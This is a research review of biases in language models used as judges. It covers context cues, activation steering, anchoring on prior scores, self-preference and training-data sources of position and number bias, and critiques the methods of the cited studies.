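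How a judge's scores change in response to reviews can help separate bias from sensible use of evidence. A judge that treats reviews as evidence should not lower its score when the reviewers approved, and it should rely on reviews most when it can't assess the answer itself.

### Seven cues and seven judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge*, by Xu and colleagues, is the largest study of such cues inside judge models. It used 4,500 questions, 500 from each of nine benchmarks, with answers from six models. The team made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for seven cues, and seven judges scored the results from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers a mean of 5.84.

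| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Verbosity | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Bandwagon | Most reviewers approved | −0.46 | Most reviewers disapproved | −1.56 |
| Authority | Academic-style citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
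| Sentiment | Neutral, scholarly tone | +0.17 | Emotional tone | −0.07 |
| Refinement | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | "Raw AI output", unreviewed | −0.57 |
| Diversity | Author from a favourably viewed group | −0.19 | Author is "a known extremist" | −0.94 |

Only prestige, bandwagon, refinement and diversity leave the answer's text unchanged, so only these four are strictly context cues. None of the seven involves the order of answers or rubric levels, so the study provides no direct evidence about position bias.

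Unfavourable cues lowered the average score of every judge, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by 0.02 to 0.24, but this average overstates the gains because it leaves out the two favourable cues that lowered scores. With all seven favourable cues included, Llama's average gain was 0.07.

A ceiling on the scale doesn't explain the asymmetry. The prompt told judges to be strict and to reserve scores of 7 or higher for exceptional answers, which lowered GPT-4.1's baseline from about 8.5 to 5.3 and left plenty of room for scores to rise. That instruction might also discourage judges from raising a score, but GPT-4.1 showed the asymmetry under a more lenient prompt too.

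The reviewer notes are the most revealing case because even approval lowered Llama's scores. If the effects of a note's presence and content are additive, its presence lowered the score by about 1.0 point and its content moved the score by about 0.55 in either direction. For refinement, the same calculation gives 0.1 for presence and 0.67 for content. Much of the drop from "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" may therefore come from the presence of a note rather than the reviewers' opinion. A neutral note, such as one saying that 100 people had read the answer, would test this.

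The drop was also largest on questions where a judge should need the reviewers least. Disapproval lowered scores by 2.46 points on CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions, but by only 1.38 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Differences in the starting scores could explain some of this gap, but both patterns suggest that Llama's response was mostly bias rather than sensible use of evidence.

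Xu and colleagues defend the same conclusion with human ratings. For each of four cues, three graduate students compared 250 pairs of answers with and without the cue. The average overall ratings ranged from 2.96 to 2.99, on a scale where 3 means equal quality. But people can easily see that two versions of an answer are almost identical when they compare them side by side. A fairer test would ask people to score one version at a time, as the judge did.

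The layout of the prompt also makes the results harder to interpret. The notes came between the markers for the start and end of the response, so a judge could reasonably have graded them as part of the answer. The printed templates also have a slot for the answer but none for the question, although the paper's formal definition of a prompt includes both. A judge without the question would have more reason to rely on reviewers. Repeating the test with the notes outside the markers and the question included would show how much these details matter.

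### Estimating a bias direction

Xu and colleagues examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran each prompt with and without a cue, recorded the residual stream at the final position in every layer, and subtracted one vector from the other. They kept only pairs in which the score moved by at least two points in the expected direction.

From these pairs they estimated each cue's direction in six ways. Three methods summarise the differences, for example by their average or the axis along which they vary most. The other three find the boundary that best separates ordinary activations from the most displaced ones. Estimates within each group of methods nearly agreed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while the similarity between groups was 0.55 to 0.65.

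In layer 25 of Llama, the main axis explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences for a given cue, while five axes together explained 83% to 89%. The three models seem to represent the cues in partly similar ways. After the team aligned the models' activation spaces, the directions for the same cue had cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.62 across models.

### Steering scores in both directions

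The team then steered Llama at one layer, multiplying the direction by a strength α, and chose the layer and α separately for each cue. To limit damage, they required that at least 93% of outputs remain valid scores and that steering preserve the ranking of answers at least as well as adding the cue in words did. The table shows the size of the score shift, measured as the average number of points scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. "Random" is a random direction of the same length, and "Other cues" is the average for the directions of three other cues.

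| Unfavourable cue | Cue in words | Steering | Random | Other cues | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 30 |
| Bandwagon | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 | 1.38 | 31 |
| Diversity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 31 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 31 |

Across the six cues in this control, which also included unfavourable verbosity and favourable refinement, steering moved scores about 6 to 11 times as much as random directions did. The abstract's claim of an order of magnitude is therefore slightly overstated.

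Subtracting the direction from prompts that contained the cue moved scores back towards normal, closing 52% to 62% of the gap for the three cues tested and 45% to 54% on examples the team had not used to estimate the direction. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer neutrally closed only 9% to 15%, but that model wasn't told which cue was present. Someone who knew that the cue was an appended note could delete it and restore the original prompt exactly.

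### Is the direction a cause of the bias?

Xu and colleagues claim that the direction is sufficient to shift scores, but they don't claim that the judge normally uses it. Even the sufficiency claim needs care, because they selected the examples used to fit the direction by their outcome, and steering was strongest at the end of the model.

Layer 31 is the last of Llama's 32 layers, counting from 0. After it, only normalisation and the comparison with the stored token vectors remain. Suppose an answer scores 7 without a reviewer note and 4 with one. The difference between its two final vectors must include whatever makes "4" more likely than "7", since the score depends only on the final vector. Adding that difference to another answer's final vector will tend to lower its score too, whether a reviewer note, a factual error or something else caused the original drop.

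The "bias direction" may simply lower scores in general. Comparison with a random direction can't rule this out, since a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions will be almost unrelated to the difference between any two score tokens. The other cues' directions are a better control. They produced about 40% to 45% of the original shift, and might have produced more if the team had tuned α for them, so much of the effect isn't specific to the cue. The most useful control would be a direction estimated from answers that lost two points because of a real error. If it produced as large a shift, the "bias direction" would be better described as a direction for low scores.

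Steering in earlier layers provides stronger evidence. At layer 15, a bandwagon direction shifted scores by 1.74 points, almost as much as the note itself did. An authority direction shifted them by 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the written cue. In Themis, which has the same number of layers, Vasava and Jiang found almost no probability on the rating tokens until about layer 22. The directions at layer 15 must therefore act through later computation instead of directly raising the logit of a score token.

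The direction may still represent poor quality in general. Feldhus and colleagues raised ratings in one task with a direction from another, which suggests that judges have something like a shared scale of good and bad. A reviewer note might shift the judge along this scale as a real fault would. That would explain how the cue lowers the score, but there would be no separate "bias" component to remove, and subtracting the direction could hide real faults.

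A test of the natural pathway would cancel only the shift that the note causes. Xu and colleagues instead subtracted a fixed amount, which could raise a score that had fallen for another reason.

### Predicting which scores will fall

The same directions helped predict when Llama's score would drop by at least one point. A logistic regression used the activation's projection onto two of the directions at each layer. The team trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on three others, where it reached an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen drop above a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is chance. A more complex predictor reached only 0.75 on the same three benchmarks, although it did better on benchmarks it had been trained on.

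The baseline was a text-based detector, GPT-4o-mini, which was given the answer and had to guess whether an LLM judge would mark it down. Its AUC was about 0.63. It had no training on the task and no information about Llama in particular, so the comparison was uneven.

The predictor was tested on three new benchmarks, but with cues it had seen in training. Disapproving reviewers lowered Llama's scores by 1.56 points and emotional language by only 0.07, so recognising the cue would be a good way to predict a drop. A text classifier trained on the same examples would therefore be a fairer baseline. So would the judge's own score, because low scores are more likely to have fallen and the late activations largely determine the score.

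### How a reference score could act

Numbers in the prompt may work differently from verbal cues. Judges tend to give scores close to the mark on a reference answer, as Li and colleagues found, and several mechanisms could produce this:

- Copying: an attention head at the final position attends to the reference's "2" and raises the logit of "2" in the output.
- Priming: any "2" in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce a 2, whatever that number refers to.
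- A shifted standard: the judge treats the reference as an example of what earns a 2 and compares the new answer with it.

An experimenter could distinguish them by changing the prompt. The table shows the expected results for a reference marked 2.

| Change | Copying | Priming | Shifted standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reference with a better answer, still marked 2 | No change | No change | Scores fall |
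| Write the mark as "two" | Weaker pull | Weaker pull | Same pull |
| Remove the reference and put an unrelated "2" in the prompt | Little or no pull | Pull remains | No pull |

Intervening on the model's internals would also help distinguish direct copying from a shifted standard. Blocking attention from the final position to the reference's mark should remove direct copying. The effect of a shifted standard should remain, because if the reference came before the answer, the answer's tokens can already carry information from it. More than one mechanism may operate at once, so a partial reduction in the reference's effect would be informative.

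### Earlier scores as anchors

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just encountered. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether an earlier score has this effect on language models acting as judges. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 with three different prompts. The first had no extra information, the second described the text as a revision, and the third added an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 3.99, so it was always under the 4 needed for a text to be accepted.

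The third prompt lowered seven judges' average scores by a statistically detectable amount compared with the first. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 0.03. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. Because the texts were fairly good and the prior scores were always below 4, a pull towards the prior score and a general penalty for resubmitted work would usually both lower the score. Testing prior scores above the judge's normal rating would distinguish the two explanations.

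For one creative-writing text, the team also examined GPT-4.1's token probabilities. Without a prior score, "5" had a probability of 0.93 as the first digit. With a prior score, "4" had nearly all the probability, and changing that score between 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 made almost no difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response, in which the presence of a prior score matters much more than its value.

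This is hard to reconcile with copying or priming. Even when the prior score was 3.0 or 3.9, the judge gave "3" almost no probability. GPT-4.1 seems more likely to have inferred that a text sent back for revision was not excellent. Simply calling the text a revision lowered the mean score from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full information lowered it to 4.36.

But the first digit gives an incomplete picture, because a change from 4.5 to 4.2 would not alter it, and the mean of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 also used decimals. On a different text, a summary, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27. The threshold-like pattern may therefore be specific to the text or to the way the team measured it.

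Telling the judge to ignore the prior score reduced this slope almost to zero, but the overall drop on the summary stayed about the same (0.43 points without the instruction and 0.46 with it). GPT-4.1 may have responded separately to the number and to the fact that somebody had already reviewed the text. Asking for a criterion-by-criterion analysis increased both the slope and the overall drop.

The clearest sign that specific content in a prompt pulls answers towards it came from a task with labels instead of scores. GPT-4.1 sorted messages from a company's compliance system into three categories, with or without a wrong label from an earlier review. Across 219 cases, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% and raised agreement with that label from 11.4% to 18.7%. The two changes are nearly equal, so most of the added errors matched the label in the prompt. A general loss of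 confidence would have spread the errors more evenly between the two wrong categories. The warning did work in this task, keeping accuracy at 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

The team acknowledges that none of this identifies an internal mechanism. The third prompt added several pieces of information at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the prior score. A matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of that score would help.

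### Circuits for an irrelevant number

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, provide the most detailed internal evidence on anchoring, although their models answered factual questions instead of judging text. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model read a sentence about a slot machine that contained a number, the anchor, and then chose among nine numerical answers to an unrelated question. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days, the low anchor was 15 and the high anchor was 49.

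In the control prompt, a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaced the number, which keeps every later token in line. The team measured

m = logit(correct option) − logit(option equal to the anchor)

The anchor lowered m in all four models. Low anchors also lowered each model's average prediction and high anchors raised it, most strongly in the instruction-tuned Qwen model.

Owusu and colleagues traced circuits with edge attribution patching, averaging gradients between the two prompts. To test a circuit, they kept its activations from the control prompt and replaced all others with those from the anchored prompt. This restored 92% to 97% of the difference in m, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. Circuits made of whole components did worse, so the effect seems to depend on particular connections between components rather than on a few "biased" heads or MLPs.

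The circuits for low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections, and each worked almost as well for the other kind of anchor. This suggests that a model doesn't need separate mechanisms for raising and lowering estimates. The circuits differed more between base and instruction-tuned models. In the base version of Qwen, 5% of the connections restored 92% of the low-anchor effect when the team ranked them in that same model, but only 29% when they used the ranking from the tuned version.

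These results fit copying well, because a circuit that matches a number in the prompt to the same number among the options would work for both 15 and 49. But they don't establish copying, because the measure m compares only the correct option and the anchor. It can't show whether the options in between also became more likely, as they would if the estimate had shifted generally. In the instruction-tuned Llama, changes in m correlated only weakly (0.18) with changes in the average prediction for high anchors, so the two changes may come partly from different processes.

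Findings also differ on where in the model anchoring occurs. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) used activation patching and described the influence as shallow, with anchor-related tokens less important than the team expected. Owusu and colleagues found relatively early connections in Llama but middle-to-late ones in Qwen. Different methods and tasks could explain the disagreement, or anchoring may have no common location.

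An anchor's measured contribution to the output can also differ from its effect on the model's answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) divided prompts into fields and gave each field an attribution score, which is its average effect on the output's log-probability across all combinations of the other fields. Across six open models, stronger anchoring in the answers did not necessarily mean a larger attribution score for the field containing the anchor. An attribution score alone is therefore weak evidence that a reference score caused a shift.

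### Earlier items and contrast

An earlier item in a prompt can push a model's judgment away from it as well as towards it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites 2024 research in which models gave documents lower relevance scores when they had just judged highly relevant ones. The paper itself reports that the facts of earlier cases also push judgments away from those cases. It studies these facts separately from the recorded decisions.

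A shifted standard can explain this contrast, since an average document looks worse after an excellent one. Copying can't explain it, because a high score for the previous document should then raise the next score. A scored reference answer may therefore have two opposite effects, with its score pulling the judge's score closer and its quality pushing the judge's score away.

The same review describes an experiment with 12 models in which the positive or negative tone of earlier conversation turns shifted later judgments of a fixed item. The shift was largest when the model was uncertain about the item. This is consistent with the fact that a small influence can change the score when a verdict is close. A judge could also reasonably rely more on context when it is unsure, so the pattern alone doesn't show bias.

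Some developers use anchoring deliberately. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding a scored example from the same category to make a judge's scores more consistent. The example could be a good answer, a bad answer or one of each, and another version used one from a different category. Comparing these versions would show whether the example works by clarifying the task or just by introducing a number. This matters because a clearer standard should help on new material, but a pull towards one number will push the scores closer together.

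### Labels that name the author

An answer's score can also change when the prompt says who wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", because model names such as "GPT-4" and "GPT-2" imply a difference in quality. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria. Since the models wrote no text of their own, a judge could not recognise its own style.

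The team first collected scores without labels. For each judge, they then found 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally, each pair containing one of its own and one from another model. They gave each selection both labels in turn, so half of the labels were false.

The label "your own selection" raised the score by 0.43 points relative to "another language model". The true author made almost no difference (0.02 points), and the label had the same effect whether or not it was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "another" label. Compared with no label, six judges raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "another". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels.

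Averaging the ten judges' results gives a gain of 0.15 for "own" and a loss of 0.28 for "another". The larger loss resembles the asymmetry that Xu and colleagues found, but it could also arise because both labels add the information that a language model made the selection. If judges mark down machine-made work, that information would reduce the gain and increase the loss. A label naming a human author would help to separate these effects.

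This experiment shows more clearly than the reviewer notes whether the judge was using evidence. In the first round, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than those of other models. If it used authorship as evidence of quality, the "own" label should have lowered its scores. Instead, that label produced scores 0.65 points higher than the other label did. The judge couldn't see its earlier scores, so it couldn't have known its own record, but it still responded to the label in the opposite way to what that record would justify.

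The effect also appeared when the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A simple preference for higher numbers can't explain opposite shifts on the same scale. The label must have affected how the judges assessed each criterion, or activated some association between authorship and each criterion. Chae and colleagues did not examine activations, so it remains unknown where in the model the label has its effect.

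## Training data and fine-tuning as sources of bias

Training sets a judge's weights, so in a loose sense every learned preference comes from data. A useful explanation has to include a specific stage of training, a pattern in that stage's data, and a prediction of how the judge would change if that pattern changed. The table gives one example for each of three stages.

| Stage | Possible pattern in the data | Bias it predicts | Test |
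|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | Most star ratings are 4s and 5s | Too many high scores, already present in the base model | Rebalance the ratings and pretrain again |
| Instruction and preference tuning | Sample replies avoid certain numbers or share one style | A preference that the base model lacks or has only weakly | Compare checkpoints, then tune the same base model on changed data |
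| Judge training | The better answer comes first in most pairs | A preference for the first answer | Train copies of one base model with different shares of better-first pairs |

Most of the evidence on training data as a source of bias is indirect, because no published study seems to have tested the link directly. None seems to have counted the star ratings in a judge's pretraining text, measured the order of answers in the preference data behind a widely used judge, or used influence estimates to trace a scoring bias to particular training examples.

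### What an uneven dataset would teach

Suppose the better answer comes first in a fraction p of a judge's training pairs. When the judge can't tell which answer is better, ordinary supervised training teaches it to choose the first with probability p. This adds

ln(p / (1 − p))

to the log-odds of the first answer, which is 0.41 for a share of 60% and 1.39 for 80%.

The same formula can convert a measured position preference into the training data imbalance that would match it. The preference that Zhang and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o-mini would match training data in which the better answer came second in about 76% of pairs. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, with odds of about 110 to 1, the share would be 99%. A developer would be unlikely to overlook an imbalance that large.

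A smaller imbalance could still be responsible if the judge was trained by reinforcement learning. When a judge is rewarded for each correct verdict and can't tell two answers apart, it does best by always choosing the position that wins more often. If that position wins 51% of the time, the judge could in principle learn to choose it in every such case. The size of a judge's bias is therefore a poor guide to the size of any imbalance in its training data.

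Similar reasoning applies to star ratings, which cluster at 5 on many review sites. If "5" follows the word "Rating" six times as often as "3" does in the training data, a model with no other information will give "5" a logit about 1.8 higher than "3". In Li and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, which fits this pattern. But the same result could also occur if most of the answers were good, if preference tuning had made the model lenient, or if the model favoured the last level of the rubric.

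A match between the score a judge overuses and a common score in some kind of training text is weak evidence that the text caused the bias. School grades, surveys and film reviews each have their own common scores, so anyone who looks for a match will probably find one. Judges also overuse different scores, although their developers probably use much of the same web text. Mistral-Small overused 4, for example, while most of Asato and colleagues' judges overused 3. To show that star ratings matter, a researcher would have to change them in the training text and find that the judge's scores changed too.

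### Instruction tuning and number choice

The clearest evidence that a particular stage of training changes number preferences comes from Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions by asking each for a random integer from 1 to N, where N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families and had at most 8 billion parameters.

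Earlier researchers had mostly counted sampled replies. Ansari instead computed the probability of each number from the model's token probabilities:

P(n) = Σ P(tokens that spell n) × P(the model then stops)

The sum covers the number's spelling with and without a leading space. Without the second factor, the probability of "1" would include every reply that starts with "1", such as "17". After rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, Ansari measured their distance from an even spread:

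D = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

D is the share of probability that would have to move to make all numbers equally likely. The table shows medians across the models.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| D for 1 to 5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| D for 1 to 10 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| D for 1 to 100 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Probability of 1, relative to 2–4 (range 1 to 5) | 0.60 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of 5, relative to 2–4 (range 1 to 5) | 0.60 | 0.0007 |
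| Multiples of 10, relative to an even spread (range 1 to 100) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Odd numbers relative to even ones (range 1 to 100) | 1.16 | 2.09 |

The last row leaves out multiples of 5, the two endpoints and each model's favourite number, because those would distort the comparison.

After tuning, all 15 models spread their probability less evenly across the numbers from 1 to 30. The increase in D ranged from 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.831 for Gemma-3-4B, which ended up putting nearly all of its probability on 17. Ansari concludes that tuning introduces a tendency to avoid round numbers and strengthens base models' existing tendency to avoid endpoints.

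Tuning doesn't give every model the same favourite number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs of base and tuned models and fell in five. Qwen3-1.7B's base version chose 17 more often than any other number, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99%. On the shorter ranges, which are closer to scoring scales, the models' choices were much more alike. When the range was 1 to 5, the most likely number was 3 in 30 of 33 tests of tuned models and 13 of 16 tests of base models, so here tuning mainly strengthened an existing preference.

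The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the base models received a prompt with two worked examples, while the tuned models received a chat prompt with the start of the reply filled in, so the prompts may account for part of the difference. Second, "instruction tuning" covers everything the developers did between the two checkpoints, which often includes preference tuning.

Ansari suggests, but did not test, that the tuning data may carry human habits of number choice. The developers of OLMo 2 and SmolLM2 have released much of their tuning data, contrary to Ansari's statement that it is not public for any of the models, so someone could search it for requests for random numbers. The tuning method could also explain the concentration without any such examples, because it rewards a model for giving a good reply rather than a varied set of replies.

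### From random numbers to scores

If these preferences carried over fully to scoring, a tuned judge would almost never give a 1 or a 5 on a five-point scale. The penalty for a 5 in the table amounts to about 7.3 in log-odds, which even an excellent answer might not overcome. DeepSeek-V3 clearly has no such penalty when it scores answers, although Ansari did not test that model. The preferences could still carry over more weakly.

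The random-number preferences depend on the prompt. Asato and colleagues found that their Llama and Prometheus judges favoured the highest number in the range, while tuned models in Ansari's tests nearly always avoided it. The two studies used different wordings and ranges. Correcting scores for these preferences helps on some tasks, but that alone doesn't show that instruction tuning caused the preferences to appear in the scores.

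Ansari did not test scoring. An experimenter could do so by asking base and tuned versions of several models to score the same answers and to pick a random number in the same format. If the preferences carry over, the models whose number choices changed most should also show the largest matching changes in their scores. Moving the scale from 1–5 to 3–7 would help to distinguish a preference about the digit 5 from avoidance of endpoints, because 5 would become the midpoint and avoidance of endpoints would no longer affect it.

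### Do judges favour familiar text?

Many judges favour their own answers even when the prompt doesn't say who wrote them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find familiar, and that their own text is simply the most familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

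A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Training lowers perplexity on text like the training data, so a judge that prefers low-perplexity text would tend to prefer text like the data it was trained on.

The team used 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between answers from two models. They defined self-preference as

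(how often the judge chooses its own answer when people did) − (how often it chooses the other answer when people did)

GPT-4 had the highest self-preference score of the eight judges, at 0.52 (94.5% − 42.5%). For six open judges, the team then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with human ones. Four of the six favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges favoured an answer about equally whether or not they had written it.

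This evidence supports the familiarity account but has gaps. The test omits GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities were unavailable. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity text and assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to those of others, yet slightly underrated its own. Perplexity also varies with style and length. If judges score formal text higher than people do, and formal text has low perplexity, the same pattern would appear even if familiarity had no effect.

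### Testing the familiarity account

In *Fairness or Fluency?* (January 2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether perplexity could explain a preference for certain languages. (They are not the team behind *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*.) Seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 15 languages. When the question and only one of the answers were in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore language.

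An answer can have high perplexity just because its wording differs from the way the judge would normally reply. To reduce this problem, the team collected each judge's natural reply to a question, had GPT-4.1 fit both answers into that wording, and measured perplexity only over the words that differed. They then compared two regressions:

preference = α₀ + α₁ × (difference in log perplexity)

preference = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in log perplexity) + (a constant for each language pair)

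The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained on several languages, adding language as a factor explained more of the variation. The gain was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much smaller for Chinese. The team concludes that language bias is not just a preference for low perplexity.

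That seems right, but the regressions may understate the role of perplexity. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, noise in the perplexity measurements would make perplexity seem to explain less and language more. A straight line may also fit the relationship poorly, in which case the language constants would absorb some of the error. The correlation also doesn't establish a cause, because a judge that can identify the right answer should both prefer it and assign it a higher probability.

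A more direct test of self-preference comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges decided whether an answer met a single requirement, such as passing a particular test of its code. The team measured

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share for unrelated models)

so a judge without self-preference has a ratio of 1. In two of the benchmarks, IFEval (following instructions) and LiveCodeBench (programming), a program can check each requirement. In HealthBench (medical chat), the standard was a vote among five judges. These are the combined ratios for nine open judges:

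| Outputs | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own outputs the judge recognised as its own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own outputs the judge did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, self-preference should nearly disappear among outputs that are all familiar. It did on the first two benchmarks, but not on LiveCodeBench, where the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.10 to 2.61. Perplexity still varies among outputs in the same quarter, so familiarity may still have some effect. Recognition separated the programming results more clearly, but the team did not control which outputs a judge recognised. Those outputs may also have been the most typical of the judge's style, and therefore the most familiar.

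Language models used as judges don't all favour their own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings that judges gave their own answers with the average from other judges. On one benchmark, GLM-4-Flash overrated itself by 90%, while GPT-4o underrated itself by 38%. A general preference for familiar text should make both models overrate themselves, so something else must at least sometimes outweigh it.

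Some apparent self-preference may be error. A judge that gets a question wrong will often accept the same wrong answer from itself, and might accept it from another model too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, although those examples made up 89.6% of the total self-preference by probability.

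Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failed code tests but only about 2% of those from unrelated models. Strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so they also looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and a rival had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failure as the rival's.

Rewriting the answers is a stronger test than sorting them by perplexity. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two base models in the same lively style. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other judges gave them. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Style therefore seems to matter, but a shared style would make a judge's own answers both less familiar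 and harder to recognise, so the test can't separate the effects of familiarity and recognition.

The team also trained two different models on the same dataset, and self-preference fell in both. Few experiments change the training data, and this one shows that fine-tuning data can affect the bias. The result is ambiguous in the same way as that of the rewriting test, because models trained on the same replies tend to write alike.

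### Base models and tuned models

Chen and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of the same model. Against the same kind of opponent, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference was 25.6 points before tuning and 0.2 after. They conclude that self-preference already exists after pretraining, and that later training doesn't necessarily make it worse.

However, weak judging can look like self-preference on their measure. If a model's answers deserve to win 25% of the time, a judge that picks at random will still choose them 50% of the time, which gives a self-preference of 25 points without any preference. A base model is likely to judge less reliably than its tuned version. Each version also judged its own answers, so the answers changed along with the judge. Having both versions judge the same set of answers would remove that second problem.

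Comparing more than two checkpoints can narrow down which training stage a preference appears in. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn (2026)* did this for OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints. The paper measured a preference for harmless options rather than a scoring bias, but the same method would work for a scoring bias. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference barely changed during supervised tuning on sample replies, then jumped during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

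OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages without developing the preference. Its DPO pairs compared strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct pairs compared chat replies. This difference suggests that the content of the pairs mattered more than DPO itself, though the two versions may differ in other ways. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for position bias, although these checkpoints would make it possible.

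Without training checkpoints, researchers can compare models from the same family, but this is much weaker evidence. *Reliability without Validity (2026)* measures position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for answer A, with each pair shown in both orders. The bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training could explain the difference, but so could size, and Google hasn't published enough about either model to tell.

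*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning (2025)* used a stronger design, called cross-tuning. The researchers tuned pretrained models with different patterns of bias, each on the instruction data originally used for another. If a bias comes from the instruction data, it should appear in whichever model is tuned on that data. They also repeated the tuning with different random seeds to measure how much the biases varied by chance. Across 32 cognitive biases, the pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data, and the seed had a smaller effect.

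That study tested biases drawn from psychology rather than from judging tasks, so the result may not hold for rubric order or score labels. Cross-tuning can separate the effects of instruction data from those of everything before it, but it can't separate the effects of pretraining text from those of architecture, because each pretrained model combines the two.

### Training on both orders

If an imbalance in answer order causes position bias, balancing the order should reduce it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* randomised the order while training its judge, whose verdicts then stayed consistent when the answers were swapped. The paper credits the random order, but the less consistent judges it compared with its own came from other teams and differed in their data and training method. A fair comparison would train the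 same judge again with a fixed order.

*J1 (2025)* tried several ways to reduce position bias while training a judge by reinforcement learning. These methods helped, but the best pairwise version's verdict still changed when the answers swapped places in up to 20% of cases. Some of those cases may be close calls or random variation rather than a preference for one position. A pointwise version avoids the problem but gave both answers the same score in at least 9% of cases.

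Even if fine-tuning on balanced data removed the bias completely, this would not show that unbalanced data had caused it. Suppose a judge's architecture gives the first answer an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, and its earlier training data was balanced. The advantage causes errors on new pairs in balanced order, so fine-tuning on those pairs will favour any change to the weights that cancels it, and the bias will disappear.

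The *UDA* method supports the same point without retraining the judges. It uses a small separate network to adjust the ratings from ten judges towards their consensus. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, but it does not show why the judges disagreed.

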